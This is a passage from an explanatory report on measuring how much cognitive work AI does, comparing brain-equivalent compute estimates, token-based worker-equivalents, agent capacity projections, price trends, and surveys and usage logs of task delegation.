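The method is somewhat more useful for estimating dates than levels. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock of running chips kept growing at that rate from 16 million brain-equivalents, it would reach 8 billion around the end of 2032, using 10¹⁵ for the brain. Using 10¹³ moves the date to 2027, and using 10¹⁷ moves it to 2037, so a 10,000-fold range in estimates for the brain changes the date by only ten years. The growth may not last that long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year,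 almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI doubts that the largest developers can keep expanding at their recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Why brain-equivalents are not a measure of work

Computers need suitable software to do cognitive work. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is 400 brain-equivalents at Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody could have used it to replace even one office worker. Today's models are far more capable, yet by the formula Fugaku would count as 400 brain-equivalents whether it ran a modern language model or a weather forecast.

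Even with good software, memory speed often limits a model more than arithmetic does. Chips have to fetch a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory before they can calculate with them. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, the size of an 8-bit parameter. But a language model needs only about two operations per parameter to produce a token. A chip serving a single user would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory and use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. This works less well for long documents and long conversations, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's text. Epoch AI notes that in such cases memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes its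 output.

Storage can also be a limit. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, and had to regenerate them at every time step. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ connections needs one byte, storing them all takes 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one brain would need 1,250 chips, and OpenAI's fleet would amount to about 1,400 brain-equivalents by memory, compared with 1.7 million by arithmetic. An AI can do useful work without storing anything like a brain's connections or performing anything like its operations, so both counts are open to the same objection.

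Training causes a different problem because it uses an enormous amount of computation without serving anyone. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A developer that trained it and then labelled a million pictures would have used 99.9% of its computation on training. The formula counts only inference, so it excludes training. For a fair comparison, it should also exclude human schooling and practice, which a count of all living brains includes.

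The most serious problem is that no single rate converts brain operations into equivalent machine operations, because the amount of thinking each operation accomplishes depends on the task. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second, someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 10¹⁶ operations on a problem that a chip solves with one. But brains seem to accomplish much more per operation than machines do on other tasks, such as learning to drive from a few dozen hours of practice.

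The amount of cognitive work AI can do with a given amount of computing power also changes as engineers find more efficient ways to run models. Hilbert and López wanted to adjust for improving algorithms but knew of no statistics on which algorithms the world's computers were running. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Converting computing capacity into brain-equivalents would capture only the 2.6-fold growth.

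## Converting AI output into human workers

A *worker-equivalent* is the amount of AI activity that matches one employee's working day, on tasks the AI can do. Counting in workers avoids having to know how fast the brain computes, because both sides of the comparison can be in tokens:

worker-equivalents = tokens AI models generate per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

The difficulty is in the second number. Nobody has observed a person producing tokens, so each estimate has to assume a rate.

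### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla made this calculation for Epoch AI. They first used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated each day.

One estimate starts from the same hardware as Epoch AI's brain-based figure, 480,000 H100-equivalents performing about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and a guess that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

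The other method started from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and that growth suggested about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for businesses and programmers who use the model through their own software gives 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. The message count is the most reliable input, since the message length and the size of GPT-5 are both guesses.

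Denain and colleagues then had to convert a human working day into tokens, and again tried two approaches. If people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they process about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, a day. The figure of 30,000 tokens an hour in the imaginary claims office comes from this estimate. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The second approach used tests by METR, a research organisation that gives AI models software tasks and measures how long human programmers need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Matching an eight-hour day would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match a day's work by between 2.4 and 24 million people.

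Epoch AI combined the approaches because the right exchange rate between tokens and human work depends on the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator's thinking time converts to, but it needs many more to debug a program. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It applies only to tasks that AI can do, and Epoch AI stressed that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees.

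The article's one-line summary gives "tens of millions", which fits the thinking-speed approach better than the final answer of 7 million. The article makes a similar mistake when it describes the brain-based estimate for the same hardware, about 100,000 workers, as 500 times smaller. That estimate is only 70 times smaller than 7 million. A 500-fold gap would require 50 million workers, so the summary's figure and the 500 may both be left over from an earlier draft.

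The gap shrinks from 70-fold to 20-fold if the brain-based figure uses an eight-hour working day. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day among 7 million workers gives each about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second during working hours. That is below Carlsmith's central figure for the brain but within the range he finds plausible, so the two methods are compatible.

### Which tokens to count

One could easily choose a different human rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies 600 words a minute for a person rather than 380. One could also ignore thought and count only what people write down, as a company might if it wanted its AI's output to equal that of more workers.

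| What stands for a person's working day | Tokens | Workers matched by 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 3,000 words | 4,000 | 4.8 billion |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Thinking at 600 words a minute | 380,000 | 50 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

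The conversion in the first row would make OpenAI's output alone equivalent to more workers than the world's entire paid workforce in 2025, which is absurd. It leaves out the considerable reading and thinking a person usually does before writing 3,000 words. The rows based on METR's tasks are the most defensible because they compare finished work, but they cover only software.

Another mistake is to divide the number of tokens models generate by the number they read and write per workday, because models read far more than they write. *Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed on converting chips into workers, cites a test on AI research problems in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in each eight-hour run. If each run matched a day's human work, dividing 19 trillion generated tokens by the tokens written per run would give 38 million workers. Dividing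 by the tokens read and written would give 640,000.

Agents read so much because they repeatedly reread the same text. Suppose that each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the agent rereads the whole record at every step. After n steps it has read 1,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens. That is about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and 20 million after 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Developers reduce the computation needed by storing, or *caching*, the results of earlier reading, but the reread tokens can still appear in the total.

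The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, OpenRouter attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to people using models directly, on a seven-day average. Agents' use had grown 14-fold since February and people's 2.8-fold. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached text. Without it, agents used at most about 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the 1.4 trillion for people, though some of the people's tokens were probably cached too. OpenRouter also puts some traffic in a mixed category, and it infers which traffic comes from agents from patterns such as the timing of requests.

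The same uncertainty affects the largest published totals. Epoch AI checked its 19 trillion against Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. That total probably includes input as well as output. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, it converts to 130 million workers, but if 85% of the tokens were cached text being reread, the result would be 20 million. A token total is therefore hard to interpret unless the company reports new input, cached input and output separately.

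### From workers to a share

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents is 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion paid workers and 0.7% of a billion knowledge workers. Because the models also run at weekends, they supply 49 million working days a week, the same as about 10 million people working five days each. This raises the share of knowledge workers to 1%, but the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Across the confidence interval, AI's share of the combined total of workers and worker-equivalents ranges from 0.04% to 23%.

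OpenAI's 7 million worker-equivalents are a tiny fraction of the world's labour force, but they outnumber the staff of the leading AI developers, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, by 700 to one. If the models could do AI research and OpenAI assigned them to it, they could have a large effect on that field.

These percentages are not yet AI's share of knowledge work. The billion people do all kinds of tasks, including ones AI fails at, while the 7 million worker equivalents apply only to tasks AI can do. Some of the tokens also don't replace paid work, since ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages include homework and recipes. The figure also mixes activity with capacity, because it combines real message counts with an estimate of what OpenAI could deploy.

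Models have improved so much since GPT-5 that it is uncertain how much the restriction to "tasks AI can do" matters today. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. This means that one cannot simply read worker-equivalents as employees, though their number need not be zero, because a model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee hours.

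### Workers per chip

In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed uses the price of running models on METR's tasks to estimate that about $6 of computing does an hour of expert human labour. Renting an H100 costs roughly $12 an hour, so this is half an hour of chip time. Nvidia's chips in use at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, so if all of them ran models, they could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. The post compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add around 1% to the world's knowledge workforce, even if it could do every task.

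That comparison treats people as if they worked day and night. Eight million hours of work every hour, over a 168-hour week, equals the weekly work of 34 million people working 40 hours each, or 3.4% of a billion. The estimate also depends on the rental price of chips. If it were 3 dollars an hour instead of 12, 6 dollars would buy two hours of chip time instead of half an hour, and the estimate would be four times lower. The 6 dollars is what a customer pays, so it also includes the AI company's profit and other costs.

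The post's estimate is closer to Epoch AI's per chip than the totals suggest. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers from 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip. The post's figure of two hours of labour per chip-hour gives 48 hours of labour a day, equal to six workers on eight-hour days. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.4, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

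One can also start from the chips that trained a model and ask how many copies they could run afterwards. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and generating a token takes about two. If a company trains a model on D tokens over T seconds and then uses the same chips equally efficiently to run it, the number of copies working at human speed is

copies = 3D ÷ (T × tokens per second for one person)

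With 10 trillion training tokens, a 100-day training run and 10 tokens a second for a person, the formula gives about 350,000 human-speed copies. The model's size doesn't affect the result, because a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the computing power both to train and to run. Training on ten times the data in the same period requires ten times the chips, which can then run ten times the copies. This is one reason forecasts of AI populations climb so steeply from one generation of models to the next. The formula leaves out any other chips the company has. It also overstates how many copies the training chips can run, since chips usually achieve less of their maximum speed when running models than when training them.

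### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year after its first estimate, Epoch AI published another using a different unit, the AI agent. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. They projected how much high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component that limits chip production, manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027. They used this to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, could be built, then multiplied that number by how many sessions each chip could run at once.

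The chips could run 33 to 171 million of the most capable agents at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as many as a 40-hour employee, so Li and Bye equate the agents' hours with those of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If the agents worked alongside a billion knowledge workers, they would work 12% to 41% of the combined hours.

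The choice of model matters even more. The same chips could run 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Those sessions would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers and make AI's share almost 90%. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million sessions for Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the comparison. The hardware could thus run at least 30 times as many DeepSeek agents as Claude agents, but a headcount treats an agent of either kind as equal.

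An hour of running time is also a less precise measure of work than an hour of completed work. Li and Bye count one agent-hour as one human hour, though they acknowledge that agents often work much faster and that the quality varies. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the technology blog 01.me, sets a stricter standard that many of Li and Bye's sessions would not meet. It reserves the term "digital employee" for a system that takes a rough request, such as researching competitors and writing a report, then plans and finishes the job by itself over a normal working week.

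Their figures describe future capacity and assume that every chip runs agents. They also consider a case where only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. By simple proportion, that share would equal the hours of 28 to 140 million employees. At current prices, customers would pay $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year for it. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Many of these agents will never run unless prices fall or demand grows faster than it has so far.

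The modelled capacity may be too high as well. A later Epoch AI index estimates how many agents each type of chip can serve. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that in a check with one model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted.

### How fast the number grows

The number of worker-equivalents rises when companies install more chips and when each chip does more work. In their 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that each year the hardware grows 2.5-fold and running models becomes 10 times as efficient. They multiply these figures to estimate that AI's cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by 4 to 5% a year.

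Most of this difference comes from the efficiency estimate. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's research, and people's contribution grows by 4% a year. If AI's contribution grows 25-fold each year, its share reaches 20% after one year and 85% after two. If only hardware improved, AI's contribution would grow 2.5-fold each year, and its share would reach 2.4% after one year and 5.5% after two.

The hardware estimate matches the growth in chip sales since 2024, but it may be too low, because Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds faster growth once memory and the connections between chips are included. This pace may not last, because much of it came from an unusually large improvement between two generations of Nvidia chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity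 for agents as those sold a year earlier.

Evidence for the tenfold gain in efficiency comes mostly from prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold annual fall on a different set of tests, so tenfold is a reasonable figure for prices. The decline slows after a score is first reached. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports from the same Epoch AI study that the cost falls by about 66% a quarter at first but by 32% two years later, which would mean 75-fold and 5-fold falls over a full year.

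Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency because they also fall when competition cuts profits or chips become cheaper, and neither makes an existing chip do more work. Multiplying the whole fall in price by the growth in hardware therefore overstates the growth in AI labour. If better software accounted for only a threefold gain within a tenfold yearly fall in price, 2.5-fold growth in hardware would make labour grow 7.5-fold a year, not 25-fold. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, in which case the price of a given score falls faster than the price of useful work.

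**Price per token and price per task.** An employer pays for finished work, and a cheaper token does not guarantee a cheaper task:

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model charges 10 dollars per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens on an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time. A new one charges 2 dollars per million, uses 1 million tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The price per token has fallen by 80%, yet an attempt costs 2 dollars instead of 1. Without checking, a completed task costs 2.50 dollars instead of 4. If an employee spends ten minutes checking each attempt, at 50 dollars an hour, it costs about 13 dollars instead of 37, and more than 10 of those 13 dollars pay for the employee's time. (The formula assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success. If the model cannot do the task at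 all, no number of attempts will help.)

Price per token would therefore be misleading here. It fell while the cost of an attempt doubled, and it does not reflect the gain in reliability, which is the only reason the finished work became cheaper.

Growth in worker-equivalents may be slower for harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* observes that much of the recent improvement on advanced tests has required more expensive models. The cost of last year's abilities falls sharply, but a company that keeps moving to the best model and giving it harder work may see its bill rise. Growth of 25-fold could therefore be roughly right for tasks that AI can already do, if most of the price fall reflects efficiency, but much too high for work at the limit of its abilities. If the cost of using AI to do an hour of human work stays constant at that limit, worker-equivalents there grow only as fast as the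 hardware.

caseymilkweed projected in 2025 that there would be enough computing power to automate 1% of knowledge work that year, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, because the cost of running models was falling at least tenfold a year. Li and Bye's later figures suggest that this depends on which model does the work. By hours, the chips shipped through 2027 could exceed the knowledge workforce eight times over with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but would reach at most 70% of it with the most capable models.

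The faster the growth, the less the starting estimate affects the date at which AI would match a given number of workers. A hundredfold error in that estimate would move the date by about 17 months if growth is 25-fold a year, three years if it is 4.6-fold and five years if it is 2.5-fold. An error that large is outside Epoch AI's confidence interval in either direction.

More worker-equivalents also may not produce proportionately more results. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. If a project depends on a six-week experiment, adding a million agents would leave most of them waiting for the result.

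## Counting the tasks and hours that workers hand to AI

Worker-equivalents start from the machines and work out how many people they might match. It is also possible to start from the work, by asking people what they use AI for or by looking at what they type into it. Researchers who do this take a list of tasks, usually from O*NET, and try to find out how many workers use AI for each task, how much of it the AI does for them, and how many hours it takes. Then

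AI share = sum of (hours × fraction of workers who use AI × fraction of the task AI does for them) ÷ sum of hours

The hours counted are what the work would take without AI. Suppose claims clerks spend 10 hours a week reading files and 30 hours on the phone. Half of the clerks use AI for reading, and it does 40% of their reading. AI then does an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 hours of work a week per clerk, or 5% of the 40-hour total.

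Surveys are good for estimating how many people use AI, because they also reach people who don't. AI companies' records of what their users ask for, known as *usage logs*, show the requests in much more detail. Neither source provides much information about how many hours of work people hand to AI.

### What AI could do and what it does

AI could do roughly 94% of the tasks in software work, people use it for about 57%, and it mostly does about 10%. These figures come from two sources and cover slightly different groups of workers, but 94% is probably far higher than the share of software work that AI does.

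The 94% comes from a March 2026 paper on the labour market in which Anthropic compared what language models could do in theory with what people were using Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could speed up 94% of tasks, while Claude covered 33%. (The second figure sometimes circulates as 36%, but the paper gives 33%.)

The theoretical figure uses the same 2023 ratings as Bouquet and Sheffi, in which a task counts if a model could at least halve the time it takes. Tasks for which the model would need extra software get half weight. A programmer who fixes a bug in half the time still does the other half of the work, so 94% exposure amounts to much less than 94% automation. The ratings also predate newer models, which can probably speed up some of the tasks that scored zero.

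The 33% is harder to interpret. Anthropic counted a task as covered if a model could in theory speed it up and enough people used Claude for it at work. It gave automated use full weight and collaborative use half weight, then averaged across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it. So 33% could mean that people automate tasks that take up 33% of working time, or that they collaborate with Claude on tasks that take up 66%, or something in between. Once use of a task passes the threshold, the task counts as covered whether one programmer in fifty uses Claude for it or nearly all of them do, so the figure doesn't show how many programmers use Claude. It also excludes work done with other companies' models.

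So not all of the gap between 94% and 33% is new work that AI could readily take over. Some of it is work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. For other tasks, the law, missing software or the need for a human check may prevent people from using AI. For example, the 2023 ratings count authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

Cost can matter more than any of these, as it does for physical work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and language models or robots could do about 80% of all job tasks, measured by working time. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

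Figures for actual use seem to carry some information that the theoretical ratings lack. For each additional 10 percentage points of Claude coverage, the US government's forecast of an occupation's employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Anthropic calls this relationship slight, and found none with the theoretical ratings.

### A survey of ten tasks

The best recent figures on how much of a task AI does come from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults between 10 and 19 July 2026. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so people could not volunteer. Epoch AI weighted the answers to represent all employed adults. The survey asked about ten O*NET tasks chosen to reflect common knowledge work.

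The share of people who used AI for a task, among those who do it, ranged across the ten tasks from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. It was 39% for reading work documents and 46% for analysing data. AI usually helped with only part of the task. It did most or all of the work for 10% of people who design systems or software, and for less than 7% of the people who do each of the other tasks.

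The 10% estimate is less certain than one based on all 1,106 respondents would be, because only some of them design software. If 150 of them did, 10% would be 15 people, and a 90% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 14%.

One in five respondents said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This was most common for analysing data (7.1% of respondents), reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). The question is useful because it is about something that happened, whereas "how much of this task does AI do?" requires a judgment. But it doesn't measure the amount of work, since someone who used to ask a colleague to total a spreadsheet once a month counts the same as someone who let a full-time contractor go.

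The answers are also only loosely consistent. Among all respondents, 7.1% said AI has taken over data analysis they used to delegate to someone else, but among those who do data analysis, less than 7% said AI does most or all of it. Both can be true if people still do their own analysis and AI does the part they used to delegate. Or respondents may have no settled idea of what "most of a task" means.

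### An estimate in hours

Epoch AI did not report how many hours people spend on each task or what percentage of a task AI does when it "assists with part of the work". Anyone using the survey to estimate AI's share of hours has to assume both figures.

Take software design. If AI does most or all of the task for 10% of workers, it helps with part of it for another 47%. As a central case, assume that "part" means 30% of the work, that "most or all" means 80%, and that everyone would spend the same number of hours on the task without AI. The AI share is then

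0.47 × 30% + 0.10 × 80% = 22%

All three assumptions are guesses. If "part" means 10% and "most or all" means 60%, the share falls to 11%. If they mean 50% and 100%, it rises to 34%. People who use AI may also do more or less of this work than people who don't. If they each spend twice as many hours on it, the high estimate rises to 43%, and if they spend half as many, the low estimate falls to 7%. So the survey is compatible with AI doing from 7% to 43% of software design by hours, and most of that range comes from not knowing what people mean by "part".

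The table gives the same kind of estimate for all four tasks with a published rate of use, assuming equal hours per worker. For the last three, the low estimate assumes that no workers have AI do most of the task, and the high estimate assumes that 7% of workers have it do the entire task.

| Task | Workers who use AI for it | AI does most or all of it for | AI share of hours, low | AI share of hours, high |
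|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing systems or software | 57% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Analysing data | 46% | under 7% | 5% | 27% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | under 7% | 4% | 23% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | under 7% | 3% | 16% |

If the four tasks took equally long, AI would do between 5% and 25% of the combined hours. That is well above the 1% of knowledge work estimated from OpenAI's token count, but the two figures are shares of different totals. The token estimate compared one company's models in 2025 with a billion knowledge workers worldwide. The survey covers any AI product, a year later, in a rich country, and the table leaves out all other work, such as meetings.

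### Hours saved

Researchers can also estimate how much work AI does by asking people how much time it saves. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

Those rates are averages over all ten tasks in the survey, so they may not hold for software design. If they do, about 23% of the people who design software save time by using AI, and just under 10% lose time. If the first group halves its time and the second needs a quarter more, AI saves 9% of the hours that the task would take without it, less than half of the 22% in the central case above.

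The two estimates differ because AI can do part of a task without saving anyone time. An employee may spend as long checking an AI draft as they would have spent writing one, or may use the time saved on one part of a task to do another part better. Hours saved are the better measure of how many workers a firm could do without, but they understate how much of the reading and writing AI does.

Hours spent using AI are easily confused with hours saved, but the same amount of use can mean very different AI shares of the work. Suppose someone uses AI for 4 of the 40 hours they work each week, or 10%. If those 4 hours accomplish what would otherwise take 6, AI has saved 2 hours and done 2 of the 42 hours' worth of work, or 5%. If they accomplish what would otherwise take 16, it has saved 12 hours and done 12 of 52, or 23%.

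People disagree widely about how much faster AI makes them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The staff may have better tools, more practice and more suitable work, but they also work for a company that sells AI, and the survey results don't show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from enthusiasm. Few people have timed themselves doing the same job with and without AI, so most of these answers are guesses about how long the work would have taken without it.

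Counting the hours that AI itself spends on a job avoids relying on people's guesses, but those hours may include time spent waiting. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 at the company in August 2026. That would give AI 86% of the company's working hours. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the 6 to 1 ratio includes this waiting, agents actively worked about 1.2 hours for every employee hour, and their share falls to about 55%. Neither share is comparable with the estimates above, which are in human hours.

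### What usage logs add

Logs of AI use can cover thousands of tasks, far more than a survey can list, and they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. The widest-ranging log study so far is *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which uses almost 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, separated work from other uses, and summarised each conversation. It then grouped similar conversations and matched the work-related groups to O*NET tasks.

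The study found AI use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of US workers. Among occupations with any tasks that passed the study's threshold for use, the median share of tasks that passed was 21%. At least three quarters of tasks passed in only 3% of all occupations.

A task counts toward the 21% if at least 25 people worldwide brought it to Gemini during the sample. Twenty-five accountants are enough for an accounting task to count, even if every other accountant does it without AI. Iscenko and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as meaning that workers use AI for about a fifth of their occupation's tasks.

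The percentage also depends on the size of the sample. Suppose one interaction in every two million concerns a certain task, and each comes from a different person. A sample of 15 million would contain 7 or 8 such people, too few for the task to count. A sample of 60 million would contain 30, which would be enough, even though nobody had changed how they work. Sample size may also affect comparisons between studies. In the Google data, around 30% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks above the threshold. Anthropic's first study of this kind found 36%, and the figure rose to 49% when Anthropic combined several reports. Some of that rise may be real growth in use, but combining samples would raise the figure even if use had not grown.

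In the Google study, as in the survey, people seldom handed whole tasks to AI. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, people tried to have AI do a task from start to finish in less than 10% of conversations. More often, they asked for part of a draft, a review, ideas or information. But the data exclude Google's coding agent and paid use of Gemini through Google's programming interface, including businesses' use through Google Cloud. A firm that automates a process would usually build the model into its own software, so the study probably misses much of the automation that exists.

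**Automated and collaborative use.** The Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's regular series on Claude's usage logs, divides conversations into two groups. A conversation is automated if the user hands Claude a task with little or no further input, and collaborative (Anthropic's word is "augmented") if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks for feedback. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that 41% of conversations on Claude.ai were automated in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. Collaborative use was 56%, 47% and 52% in the same months. By February 2026 it was 53%, according to the news site PPC Land.

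The heaviest automation may have moved to products that these percentages exclude, so they don't show that people have stopped handing more work to AI. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that coding tasks were continuing to move from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through its programming interface. When a programmer stops chatting with Claude about code and builds Claude into an automatic process instead, that work drops out of the site's figures, which then look more collaborative. The interface's traffic is also an imperfect measure. Its automated share fell sharply over the same months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

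For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each session on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's tool for longer, less supervised tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats and sessions in its office assistant, Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in an ordinary chat or in Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A list of tasks would not show this difference, because Claude wrote a blog post in both cases.

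Even a complete split between automated and collaborative conversations would not measure shares of work, because it counts every conversation equally. In the June data, a conversation in which Claude builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Fifteen explanations might therefore involve no more computation than one app, but they count fifteen times as much. How conversations are classified is also debatable. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, the conversation is classified as automated, even though the user judged the first version and decided what was wrong with it.

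### One company's users

Each company's logs cover only the people who chose its product. Work makes up only 14% of conversations in Iscenko and colleagues' data. On Claude, personal use accounts for about 35% of conversations on weekdays, and most of the rest is work or coursework. Estimates of how much people use AI for work could therefore differ greatly depending on which company's logs a researcher used.

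Surveys of an AI company's users are poor evidence about workers in general. The June edition of the Economic Index includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users whose answers Anthropic linked to their sessions. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, which is good evidence only of what keen Claude users expect.

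Respondents said that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had seen Claude doing in their occupations, which revealed a weakness in the logs. The gap may be partly because keen users think highly of AI, and partly because an occupation's task list includes many tasks that a given worker never does.

### Task lists written before AI

O*NET describes how people divided up work before they had AI, and AI is changing who does what. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, studied more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users who had told OpenAI their occupation. Most of the messages (61.5%) concerned generic work such as writing emails. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks that traditionally belong to a different occupation. That last share was highest among designers, at 35%. Marketing and engineering tasks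 appeared most often in messages from people in other fields.

Most logs don't record the user's job, so researchers infer an occupation from the task. When a marketer asks Claude to fix a website, the request counts towards the coverage of web developers. The 33% for computer and mathematical occupations therefore includes some work by people in other jobs. The reverse happens with managers, who made up 23% of Anthropic's survey respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude a good deal, but mostly for tasks listed under other occupations in O*NET.

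The AI share also depends on what the marketer's request replaced. A developer may have fixed the website before, in which case AI and the marketer have taken over human work. Or the marketer may have had to wait weeks for a developer, or the fault might never have been fixed, in which case the repair is new work. The log looks the same in each case. Epoch AI's question about tasks that people used to give to someone else identifies the first case, so it is one of the more informative questions in the survey, but it misses tasks that workers used to do themselves.

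Some of the new work is setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. Business Today reports that this work made up 10% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. Surveys could separate new work from the rest by also asking who, if anyone, would have done each task a few years ago.

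## Tracing how much code and scientific text AI wrote

Surveys and usage logs show what people ask AI to do, but not how much of its work ends up in a finished product. Researchers can examine software and scientific papers directly because millions of them are public. Many date from before language models existed, and these show what people wrote without AI. To trace AI's part in newer work, researchers look for labels that AI tools leave, train software to tell AI writing from human writing, or count words that language models use more than people do.

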